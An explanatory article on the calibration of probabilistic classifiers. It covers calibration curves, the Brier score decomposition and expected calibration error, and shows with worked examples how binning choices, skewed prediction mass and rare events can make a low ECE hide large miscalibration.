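# Expected calibration error and calibration curves: what they measure, and when a low error misleads

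## What it means for predicted probabilities to be calibrated

A probabilistic classifier takes a case, such as an email or a chest X-ray, and returns the probability of an event, for example that the email is spam or that the patient has pneumonia. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and the frequencies with which the event happens.

Suppose a spam filter sorts 1,000 emails. It gives 500 of them an 80% probability of being spam, but only 200 of those (40%) are spam. A user who deletes all 500 would expect one in five to be legitimate, but three in five are. The filter gives the other 500 emails a 10% probability, and 50 of them are spam, so the user can rely on that estimate.

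To state the condition in general, write X for the case, Y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), f for the classifier and f(X) for the probability it gives to the case. The classifier is calibrated if

$$E[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X).$$

E stands for the average over the cases the classifier meets, and the bar means "among cases with this prediction". Since Y is only ever 0 or 1, its average is simply the share of cases in which the event happens. So the equation amounts to a recipe: collect all the cases that received the same prediction s, count how often the event happened among them, and check that the share is s, for every s the classifier uses. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, write the same thing as P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s. For the spam filter, the left side is 0.4 where the right side is 0.8. The left side as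 a function of the prediction is the calibration curve, and a calibrated classifier has a curve that lies on the diagonal. (Real predictions seldom repeat exactly, so in practice one groups similar ones into bins; with more than two classes, one also has to choose which of the probabilities to check.)

Calibration can't be judged from a single prediction. If a classifier gives an event a 70% probability, the prediction is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that some error of this kind is inevitable for any prediction other than 0 or 1, but that ten predictions of 70% are perfectly calibrated as a set if seven of the events happen. The definition also doesn't require a "true" probability for each event. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considered this an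 advantage because forecasts are compared only with outcomes, so nobody has to decide the real chance of rain in Denver on a given Tuesday.

### Accuracy and sharpness

Accuracy, the share of cases a classifier puts in the right class, can be nearly perfect even when the classifier's probabilities are poor. In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) trained a support vector machine on simulated data. This classifier, which draws a boundary between two classes, put 99% of the test cases in the right class, but its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.14 on average and by 0.35 in the worst of ten bins. Applying a correction fitted to the data reduced the average gap to 0.00, after rounding, and left the accuracy at 99%.

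The opposite failure is a predictor that is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. In the spam example, 250 of the 1,000 emails are spam, a base rate of 25%. Suppose a second filter gives every email a probability of 25%. It uses only one value of f(X), and exactly 25% of the emails with that value are spam, so the equation holds. Dawid made the same point about a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a version with three classes. In a set of ten pictures, seven of them cats, a model that always answers "cat" with probability 0.7 has a calibration error of zero. The constant must match the base rate in the data being evaluated. If the share of spam rises to 40%, a filter that still gives every email 25% is miscalibrated by 15 percentage points.

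The constant predictor lacks sharpness, the extent to which predictions depart from the base rate. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to reading forecast plots, notes that forecasts that stay near the usual frequency of an event offer a planner little beyond that frequency. But JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of forecast researchers, notes that a forecast can be sharp and wrong. The first spam filter, which predicts 80% and 10%, is sharper than a filter that gives the same two groups their correct 40% and 10%, because its prediction for the first group is too high.

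Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated this difficulty with forecasts of a continuous quantity. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ at random and drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ. One simulated forecaster knew μ and issued exactly that curve. Another did not know μ and issued the same wide curve every time, the overall distribution of outcomes. Both passed a standard calibration check, which tests whether outcomes land equally often in every percentile of the forecast. So did two forecasters whose curves the researchers had deliberately distorted. The paper recommends maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring, among calibrated forecasters, the one whose forecasts are the most concentrated.

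A forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases can be calibrated because the definition conditions only on the prediction f(X). Dawid showed how to apply a stricter test, which selects days by a rule that uses only information available beforehand, such as all days that follow a rainy day, and compares the average forecast on those days with the frequency of rain. If it rains on 30% of all days but on 60% of days after rain, a constant forecast of 30% fails this test.

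### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the Brier score

An overconfident classifier gives probabilities that are too extreme. Of the events it puts at 90%, perhaps 75% happen, and of those it puts at 10%, 25% happen. An underconfident classifier gives probabilities that are too close to 50%. Events it puts at 60% happen 80% of the time, and events it puts at 40% happen 20% of the time. Machine-learning papers often look only at the probability given to the predicted class, called the confidence, and a classifier is then overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The first spam filter is overconfident in this sense. It labels half the emails "spam" with confidence 80% and the other half "not spam" with confidence 90%, so its average confidence is 85%, but it is right about only 65% of them.

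The Brier score is a measure of the predictions as a whole. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where n is the number of cases, and x with subscript i and y with subscript i are the i-th case and its outcome. A prediction of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's original version of 1950 adds up the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the figure for a yes/no event.) The score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected cost by giving the true probability and in no other way.

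Silva Filho and colleagues explain how the score splits into two parts. Calibration loss is the mean squared difference between each prediction and the observed frequency among cases with that prediction. Refinement loss is what remains after one replaces every prediction by that observed frequency; it comes from giving the same prediction to cases that turn out differently. The spam filters show both parts at work, with accuracy computed by labelling an email spam when its probability exceeds 50%:

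| Filter | Predictions | Observed frequency | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.165 | 0.245 | 65% |
| Corrected | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 75% |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 75% |

The original filter separates the emails as well as the corrected one, but its Brier score is worse than the constant filter's because the exaggerated 80% raises the score more than the separation lowers it. The corrected and constant filters have the same calibration and accuracy but different Brier scores. A lower Brier score therefore does not necessarily mean better calibration, although people often read it that way, because the difference may lie entirely in the refinement loss.

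### Two meanings of "skewed"

Writers call predictions skewed in two senses, and the difference matters for almost everything one does with an average error.

In the first sense, the predictions are concentrated in one part of the scale. For example, 950 of 1,000 predictions are 2%, and the remaining 50 are scattered between 10% and 90%. If 19 of the 950 events happen, the 2% predictions are exactly calibrated. *Predicting queue wait time probabilities for multi-scale computing* uses the word in this sense to describe naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every clue in a case as independent of the others. Its probabilities pile up near zero and one, and they are also miscalibrated because the clues are usually correlated.

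The second sense is bias, where the predictions err mostly in one direction. A classifier that gives 30%, 50% and 70% to events that happen 20%, 40% and 60% of the time is ten points too high throughout. The forecast guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, distinguishes overall bias, computed from all forecasts together, from conditional bias, computed within each range of forecasts. The original spam filter predicts 45% on average against a base rate of 25%, so its overall bias is 20 points, all from the emails at 80%. Overall bias can be zero even when the conditional biases are large. For example, the overconfident classifier above, with equal numbers of cases at 90% and 10%, has an average prediction of 50%, which matches its base rate.

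### From rain forecasts to neural networks

The idea of calibration is older than machine learning. In 1920 Hallenbeck published a table, reproduced by Silva Filho and colleagues, that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten ranges of probability and compares each range with how often it rained. Of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, eight were followed by rain, or 53%. In 1977 the meteorologists Murphy and Winkler reported that experienced weather forecasters were on the whole well calibrated. Dawid's 1982 paper defined a well-calibrated forecaster as one whose calibration curve is the diagonal. It also proved that a forecaster who updates daily and obeys the laws of probability must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, whatever the record so far. In 2015 Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues measured calibration by averaging the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies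 over ten bins, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE). The measure spread after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used it to show that the accurate networks of the day were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.85%, and a 110-layer ResNet had 16.53%. Lane counts about ten new calibration metrics a year since then.

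Guo and colleagues also suggested an explanation, though they did not claim to have established the cause. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by pushing the probabilities of those correct answers towards 100%. It then assigns similarly high probabilities on new images, where some of its answers are wrong. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. A simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single constant fitted on held-out data, brought the ResNet's ECE down to 1.26% without changing any predicted class.

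*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found some of the newest and most accurate among the best calibrated. This weakened a conclusion many people had drawn from Guo and colleagues' work, that bigger and more accurate networks are worse calibrated. The well-calibrated models notably included two families that don't use convolutions, the sliding image filters ResNets rely on. Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had found. But neither size nor the amount of training data explained the differences between families. For one ResNet-based model, a 300-fold increase in pretraining images left the ECE after temperature scaling essentially unchanged. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains the differences, which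 is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated.

Four years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer image models on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident rather than overconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate model was again worse calibrated, but this time because its probabilities were too low. Corrupting the images with noise and blur made the newer models less accurate but reduced their ECE. Corruption tends to lower accuracy faster than confidence, which brings the two closer together when a model starts out underconfident. The ranking also changed with the data. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers,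 regardless of generation.

"Modern neural networks are overconfident" is thus best read as a finding about the classifiers of 2017, though overconfidence persists in newer models. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested that work with both images and text were overconfident across a wide range of the scale when they stated their confidence in words, with OpenAI's o3 a clear exception. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) also found overconfidence in seven systems that reconstruct scenes from photographs and assign a confidence to each pixel. These systems are not classifiers, but the pattern is familiar. When the part that produces the confidence was trained to the optimum of its loss, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on new ones.

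## How a calibration curve and the expected calibration error are computed

Because real predictions seldom repeat exactly, one usually estimates the calibration curve by pooling predictions that lie close together, an approach that *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), a paper on reliability diagrams, calls "binning and counting". It has four steps:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, for example five bins of width 0.2, and put each prediction into the bin that contains it.
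2. In each bin, compute the mean of the predictions and the observed frequency, which is the number of events divided by the number of cases.
3. Plot one point per bin, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis.
4. Draw the diagonal and compare. Where a point lies below it, the event happened less often than the classifier predicted; where a point lies above it, more often.

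The points estimate the calibration curve. Some people draw them as bars, and others join them with a line. Lane considers bars slightly more common and lines easier to inspect.

Take 1,000 predictions that fall into five bins as follows. For simplicity, the mean prediction in each bin is also the bin's centre.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean prediction | Observed frequency | Gap | Mass | Mass × gap |
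|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.417 | mean 0.054 | 1.0 | sum 0.043 |

All five points lie below the diagonal, so this classifier predicts the event too often at every level. The ECE is the sum of the last column:

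$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{f}_b\bigr|.$$

Here B is the number of bins, p_b is the fraction of predictions in bin b, and the two barred terms are the bin's observed frequency and its mean prediction. The ECE is 0.043, lower than the unweighted average of the five gaps (0.054), because 40% of the predictions lie in the bin with the smallest gap.

One can also read the number as a count. In the first bin, the predictions add up to 40 expected events, and 32 happened. Across the five bins, the predictions exceed the observed events by 8, 5, 5, 10 and 15, for a total of 43 per 1,000 cases. A program therefore needs to keep running totals of only the number of predictions, their sum and the number of events in each bin. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) describes a similar calculation that accumulates these totals over every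 point of a map and many forecasts.

In this example the ECE equals the overall bias, the difference between the average prediction of 46% and the base rate of 41.7%, because every bin errs in the same direction. Without the absolute value in the formula, the sum always equals the base rate minus the average prediction, regardless of the bins. Lane lists this version as the expected signed calibration error. It gives the direction of the error, but it is zero for the overconfident classifier described earlier, whose errors at 90% and at 10% offset each other. With the two predictions in separate bins, that classifier's ECE is 0.15.

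### The quantity that ECE estimates

Behind the sum over bins stands a quantity that doesn't mention bins at all:

$$E\,\bigl|\,E[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\,\bigr|.$$

The inner average is the calibration curve at the prediction f(X), so the absolute value is the distance from the curve to the diagonal at that point. The outer average is over all the classifier's predictions. For the spam filter, the distance is 0.4 at a prediction of 80% and zero at 10%. The filter gives each prediction to half of the emails, so the average is 0.20.

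The "expected" in the name refers to this outer average. A number computed from a data set is only an estimate of that average, so Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) read the abbreviation as "estimated calibration error" in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*. Pooling different predictions in one bin can hide errors and make the estimate too low, while chance variation in the outcomes tends to make it too high.

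### Why ECE is not simply the area between the curve and the diagonal

ECE equals the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal only if the predictions are spread evenly over the scale, although people often describe it as that area, as Lane's review does. In the five-bin example, each gap can be drawn as a strip across the full width of its bin. Each strip is 0.2 wide and the gaps add up to 0.27, so the area is 0.054. This is the unweighted mean gap, while the ECE is 0.043.

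What is missing is a weight for where the predictions lie. Write c(s) for the height of the calibration curve at the prediction s, and w(s) for the density of predictions there, which is large where predictions are common. The population quantity is then

$$\int_0^1 \bigl|c(s) - s\bigr|\,w(s)\,ds,$$

and it equals the plain area when w(s) is 1 everywhere. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, describe it correctly, as the area between curve and diagonal weighted by the distribution of the predictions. Medical statisticians have a close relative of ECE, the integrated calibration index, which uses a smooth curve in place of bins. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index* explains that it is the mean absolute difference between each subject's prediction and the smoothed curve, and that this is the same as weighting the distance to the diagonal by the distribution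 of predictions. The smoothing can be slow on large data sets. The researchers behind *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, who predicted deaths in the population of Ontario, replaced it with 100 bins and the mass-weighted average gap, which is the ECE formula.

The weights can change the ECE a lot without changing the plot. If the example keeps its five means and five observed frequencies but has 400 predictions in the bin around 0.7 and 100 in the bin around 0.1, the plot looks the same, but the ECE rises from 0.043 to 0.067 because 40% of the predictions now have the largest gap. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for inspecting a model's probabilities, points out that two reliability diagrams can look identical but have very different calibration errors, because the markers are usually the same size whether a bin holds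 ten predictions or ten thousand.

A histogram of the predictions, under the plot or inside it, supplies the missing information. It shows which gaps count most towards the ECE and which points rest on few cases. Weather forecasters have long recognised the need for this. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, attribute the difficulty of reading these diagrams mainly to differences in the distribution of forecasts and to the choice of bins, and they cite Murphy and Winkler's 1977 paper for the same complaint. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* includes histograms under diagrams built from only 86 forecasts; ten bins would hold fewer than nine forecasts each on average. The Ontario paper warns that people can read too much into a large deviation from the diagonal in a sparse region.

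A histogram can also show a difference between forecasts that the curve doesn't. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) compares an automated weather forecast with the official one. Both curves show events forecast too often at most levels, but the histograms show that the official forecast used probabilities from 30% to 40% much more often than the automated one. The histograms have ten bins of equal width, which are different from the bins used for the curves. The two sets of bins need not match, as long as the histogram's are narrow enough to show where the predictions are.

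### Where to place the marker

Some tools place each point at the centre of its bin, though the average forecast in the bin is a better choice. An online verification tool described on the *Probability Verification* page of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, sorts forecasts into bins 10 percentage points wide and labels them by their midpoints, 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* mentions both conventions.

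Each bin's marker belongs at the mean of the bin's predictions, not at its centre, because that mean is the expected frequency of the event if the classifier is calibrated. Suppose a classifier gives every case a probability of 1%, and the event happens in 1% of cases. All the predictions fall in the bin from 0 to 10%, and a marker at their mean sits on the diagonal. A marker at the centre, 5%, makes this perfectly calibrated classifier look as if its predictions are five times too high.

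Placing the marker at the centre of the bin can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Kängsepp and colleagues give an example in which the predictions in the bin from 0 to 0.1 average 0.02 and the observed frequency is 0.08. The gap is 0.06, but with the marker at the centre it looks like 0.03. They add that a bar chart without markers doesn't show the gap either, because a calibrated bin with a mean prediction of 0.08 would have a bar of the same height.

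Their remedy is the tilted-roof diagram, which keeps the bars but tilts the top of each one by 45 degrees. This roof runs parallel to the diagonal and passes through the point given by the bin's mean prediction and observed frequency, so its vertical distance from the diagonal equals the gap everywhere in the bin. In the example, the roof climbs from 0.06 at the left edge of the bin to 0.16 at the right edge, always 0.06 above the diagonal. The roof of the calibrated bin lies on the diagonal. A reader can see both facts without any marker. The roof only shows the gap, and its height can't be read as a frequency across the bin. In the first bin of the table above, for example, it would start at −0.02, which is impossible for a frequency. The diagram still needs a histogram, because the area between the roofs and the diagonal equals the ECE only when the predictions spread evenly over the scale.

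There is also a mathematical reason for the tilt. Kängsepp and colleagues proved that ECE is what one gets by fitting a line of slope 1 to the outcomes in each bin, by least squares, and then averaging the distance from each prediction to its line. A flat line gives a different number. Suppose half the predictions in a bin are 0.02, half are 0.18, and the event happens in 10% of the cases. The mean prediction is also 0.10, so the ECE registers no gap. The average distance from the individual predictions to a flat top at 0.10 is 0.08. Lane lists the flat version under another name, label-binned calibration error, and notes that it is never smaller than ECE. (Berta and colleagues describe binned ECE as the flat case, which doesn't fit the theorem.)

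ECE in effect treats the calibration curve as parallel to the diagonal within each bin. If the real curve is steeper or flatter, ECE can miss calibration errors within a bin.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds 100 predictions in two groups:

| Group | Predictions | Events | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 0.64 | 50 | 27 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
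| Prediction 0.76 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Whole bin (mean 0.70) | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Every prediction in the bin is off by 10 points, yet the bin adds nothing to the ECE, because the first group's predictions are too high by as much as the second group's are too low. A boundary at 0.7 would separate the groups, and both gaps would then count toward the ECE. For a given set of data, splitting a bin never lowers the ECE and merging two bins never raises it, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. With a single bin for the whole scale, the ECE measures only the overall bias.

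Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, listed this cancellation among the main weaknesses of ECE. They acknowledged that it may not be enough to reduce a very badly calibrated model's ECE to zero. But they were concerned that when one model has a lower ECE than another, it is hard to know whether its probabilities are better or more of its errors cancel.

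Cancellation can also depend on which probability one puts into the bins. Go back to the 1,000 predictions in the first table, and suppose that every prediction equals its bin's mean. The ECE of 0.043 treats each prediction as the probability of the event. Many machine-learning papers use the confidence in the predicted class instead. A 10% probability of the event then becomes 90% confidence that it won't happen. The classifier is right in 92% of those 400 cases, so it is slightly underconfident. In the 300 cases where it gives the event 90%, it is right 85% of the time, so it is overconfident. Both groups now share the bin around 0.9. Together they are right in 623 of 700 cases, or 89%, which leaves a gap of one point. In the same way, the groups at 0.3 and 0.7 are right 75% and 60% of the time, which makes 67.5% together and a gap of 2.5 points. The 100 predictions at 0.5 keep their gap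 of five points. The ECE of the confidences is therefore

$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.025 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.017,$$

less than half of 0.043, for the same classifier on the same cases.

Berta and colleagues split the calibration error of a two-class model exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, measured relative to the class the model gives the higher probability. In this example, the overconfident part is 0.025, from the predictions at 0.7 and 0.9, and the underconfident part is 0.013, from those at 0.1 and 0.3. The remaining 0.005 comes from the predictions at 0.5, which their definition excludes because both classes have equal probability.

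Narrower bins can't reveal errors that cancel out among cases with the same prediction. Suppose a model predicts 70% for two equally large groups of patients, and the event happens to 60% of one group and 80% of the other. The gap at 0.7 is zero however narrow the bin. The model is calibrated at that value, and finding the difference between the groups takes more information about the patients. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that uses such information to split the cases in each bin into the two groups whose accuracies differ most, and plots both.

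### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The bins so far have had equal width, each covering the same stretch of the scale. This is the standard form of ECE. The alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, so that they are narrow where predictions are common and wide where they are rare. (Other names are equal-size, quantile or adaptive bins.)

Five equal-mass bins would each hold 200 of the 1,000 predictions in the first table. The 400 predictions below 0.2 would fill the first two bins. The third would merge the two old bins between 0.2 and 0.6, giving a mean prediction of 0.40 and an observed frequency of 0.35. It would contribute 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, the same as the two old bins together, because the mean prediction is too high in both. The fourth would hold the 100 predictions between 0.6 and 0.8 and the lowest 100 above 0.8, and the fifth would hold the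 remaining 200.

Equal-width bins are easy to read and have the same boundaries for every model, but they ignore how the predictions are distributed. Nixon and colleagues note that neural networks are usually very confident, so one or two bins out of 10 or 20 may account for most of the ECE while others hold almost no predictions. Lane cites the histogram that Guo and colleagues published for a ResNet, in which the two lowest bins are empty. An empty bin adds zero to the sum, and a nearly empty one has too few predictions for its observed frequency to be reliable.

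Equal-mass bins are narrower where predictions are concentrated, and the evidence on accuracy favours them. Nixon and colleagues ranked several correction methods by calibration error, varying the number of bins from 10 to 50, and found that the rankings changed much less with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. Berta and colleagues tested estimators on 176 two-class models, drawing new outcomes from a known calibration curve so that they knew the true error. The accuracy of ECE with 15 equal-mass bins did not differ significantly from that of their default method, which uses no bins, while ECE with 15 equal-width bins was significantly less accurate than that method. They caution that many of these models were already well calibrated, so the comparison mostly concerns small errors.

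Equal-mass bins are wide where predictions are sparse. If nearly all predictions are close to zero, the last bin may stretch from 0.05 to 1, and errors of opposite sign can cancel within it. The thunderstorm paper, whose forecasts cluster near zero, starts from 101 narrow bins and merges them until each has enough forecasts, but it lets no merged bin span more than 0.1. Otherwise, according to the paper, the sparse upper range would collapse into one misleadingly broad bin.

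Repeated values also make it hard to form bins with equal numbers of predictions. If 950 of 1,000 predictions are exactly 2%, the only way to get five bins of 200 is to divide the identical predictions arbitrarily.

### Software defaults

Kängsepp and colleagues report that most researchers use 10, 15 or 20 bins. Software defaults range more widely:

- TorchMetrics, a library of evaluation measures documented in Lightning AI's *Calibration Error*, uses 15 equal-width bins.
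- TorchUncertainty's *CalibrationError* uses 10 equal-width bins, with equal-mass bins as an option.
- PyHealth's *[core] calibration*, for medical models, and LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece*, for language models, both set 20 bins.
- MAPIE, a Python library for measuring uncertainty, sets 50. With its equal-width option, the code actually cuts the scale into 49 intervals and reserves the fiftieth bin for predictions of exactly zero.

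The widely used library scikit-learn computes the curve with the function *calibration_curve*, which uses five equal-width bins by default. Since version 1.10, it can also set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, rounded up, which gives ten bins for 1,000 predictions. The function returns the mean prediction and observed frequency of each bin, which are the coordinates for the plot, but it leaves out empty bins and doesn't return the counts. Averaging the gaps between the returned values gives the unweighted mean, 0.054 in the example, instead of the ECE of 0.043. To compute the ECE, the cases in each bin have to be counted separately.

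These settings matter most in small samples. Pavlovic works through nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads, using the confidence in the predicted class. With five equal-width bins, two predictions fall between 0.4 and 0.6, four between 0.6 and 0.8, and three above 0.8. The gaps are 0.045, 0.0625 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.104. With ten bins, one prediction, at exactly 0.70, lies on the boundary between two bins. The ECE is 0.176 if it goes into the lower bin and 0.236 if it goes into the upper bin, where Kängsepp and colleagues put boundary values.

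## Why a low expected calibration error can hide a large gap

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict a complication in 10,000 patients. It gives 9,500 of them a probability of 0.02, and 190 of these (2%) have the complication. It gives the other 500 a probability of 0.80, and 200 of these (40%) have it.

| Prediction | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed frequency | Gap | Mass | Mass × gap |
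|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,500 | 190 | 190 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| All | 10,000 | 590 | 390 | 0.039 | | 1.00 | sum 0.02 |

The calibration curve has only two points here. The one at 0.02 lies on the diagonal, and the one at 0.80 lies 40 percentage points below it. Every confident prediction is twice the observed frequency, yet the ECE is 0.02. (The L2 calibration distance, which squares the gaps before averaging them, is 0.089.)

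Most people would consider an ECE of 0.02 good. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training neural networks to be calibrated, notes that the literature has no precise criterion for an acceptable ECE and accepts anything below 10% for less critical tasks. The hospital's model, at 2%, is well below that threshold. Binning doesn't explain the low ECE, because each group contains a single predicted value. No errors cancel inside a bin, and narrower bins would give the same 0.02.

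### A region's mass multiplies its gap

The ECE has one term per bin, the bin's mass times its gap. If the predictions outside one region are calibrated, that region's term is the whole ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = p\,g,$$

where p is the mass of the region and g is its gap. For the hospital this is 0.05 × 0.40. Now keep both predictions and both observed frequencies, and change only how many of the 10,000 patients receive the prediction of 0.80:

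| Patients at 0.80 | Patients at 0.02 | Gap at 0.80 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,950 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

The first three rows have the same calibration curve, but the ECE is 40 times as high in the third as in the first. For a patient with a prediction of 0.80, the prediction is equally far off in all four rows.

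The ECE also limits the gap in each bin. No term in the sum is negative, so none can exceed the total, and a bin's gap is at most the ECE divided by the fraction of predictions in that bin. With an ECE of 0.02, a bin that holds half the predictions can be off by at most 0.04, but one that holds 5% of them can be off by as much as 0.40, as in the example. For a bin that holds 2% or less, the limit is at least 1, which any gap between two probabilities already satisfies.

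The ECE therefore depends on the mix of cases in the test set as well as on the model. If the hospital adds 90,000 low-risk patients to the evaluation, and the model correctly gives each of them 2%, the ECE falls from 0.02 to 0.002, while the 500 confident predictions stay as wrong as before. Object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image and attach a confidence to each box, routinely have this problem. Lane notes that they produce many boxes with a confidence near zero, so the first bin dominates the ECE. A detector that outputs extra wrong boxes at low confidence can even look better calibrated than its competitors.

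Selecting a subset of cases can raise the ECE. If the hospital reviews only patients with a prediction above 0.5, the ECE among them is 0.40, twenty times the figure for the whole set. Ragesh (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, measured a similar rise in a working advertising system, where successive stages narrow down the candidates before an auction. The predicted event was an ad meeting a set standard of relevance, not a click. The ECE rose from between 1.56 and 1.85 percentage points at the model's output to between 7.84 and 8.09 points just before the auction, with no change to the model.

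Selecting cases by the prediction alone changes only the weights in the ECE, not the calibration curve. If the selection rule also uses other information, the curve itself can move, so even a perfectly calibrated model may be miscalibrated on the cases that remain. Ragesh attributes the rise to the selection mechanism rather than to errors in the model, which suggests that selection did more than change the weights. In a live test in two regions, a correction designed for this problem cut the ECE before the auction by 60–71%.

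### The ceiling for rare events

When an event is rare and the predictions are small on average, the ECE can't be large, however bad the model is. The proof takes one line. For any two numbers a and b that are not negative, |a − b| ≤ a + b. Put the observed frequency of a bin for a and its mean prediction for b, multiply by the bin's mass, and add up the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b} p_b\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{f}_b\bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{b} p_b\,\bar{y}_b+\sum_{b} p_b\,\bar{f}_b = \text{base rate} + \text{mean prediction}.$$

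The hospital's ceiling is 0.039 + 0.059 = 0.098. For rarer events it is much lower. Take 100,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a model that gives a fraud probability of 100% to 100 honest payments and 0% to everything else, including all the frauds. Every alarm is false and the model misses every fraud. The base rate and the mean prediction are both 0.001, so the ceiling is 0.002, and this model reaches it:

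- The 100 accused payments have a gap of 1 and a mass of 0.001, which contributes 0.001.
- The other 99,900 payments have a mean prediction of 0 and contain 100 frauds. Their gap times their mass is also 0.001.

An ECE of 0.002 would look excellent in a results table, yet no model with the same average prediction could have a higher ECE on these data. A model that predicted 0% for every payment would have a lower ECE, 0.001. The ECE of such a model always equals the base rate, so a rare-event model with an ECE above the base rate is worse calibrated, by this measure, than one that always predicts 0%.

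A model that always answers with the base rate, like the constant spam filter, has an ECE of about zero. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, included such a baseline in a comparison of 21 kinds of classifier on real tabular data. It had the best average rank, 3.16, on ECI, a relative of ECE, but was near the bottom on log-loss, a proper score that penalises confident mistakes heavily.

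Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, simulated the effect of rarity under controlled conditions. They trained one logistic model on data with a base rate of 50% and another on data with a base rate of 1%. Each model could in principle reproduce the true probabilities exactly. They then tested both on data with the same base rate and on data where it had shifted:

| Base rate in training | Base rate in test | ECE |
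|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0963 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1097 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0094 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 |

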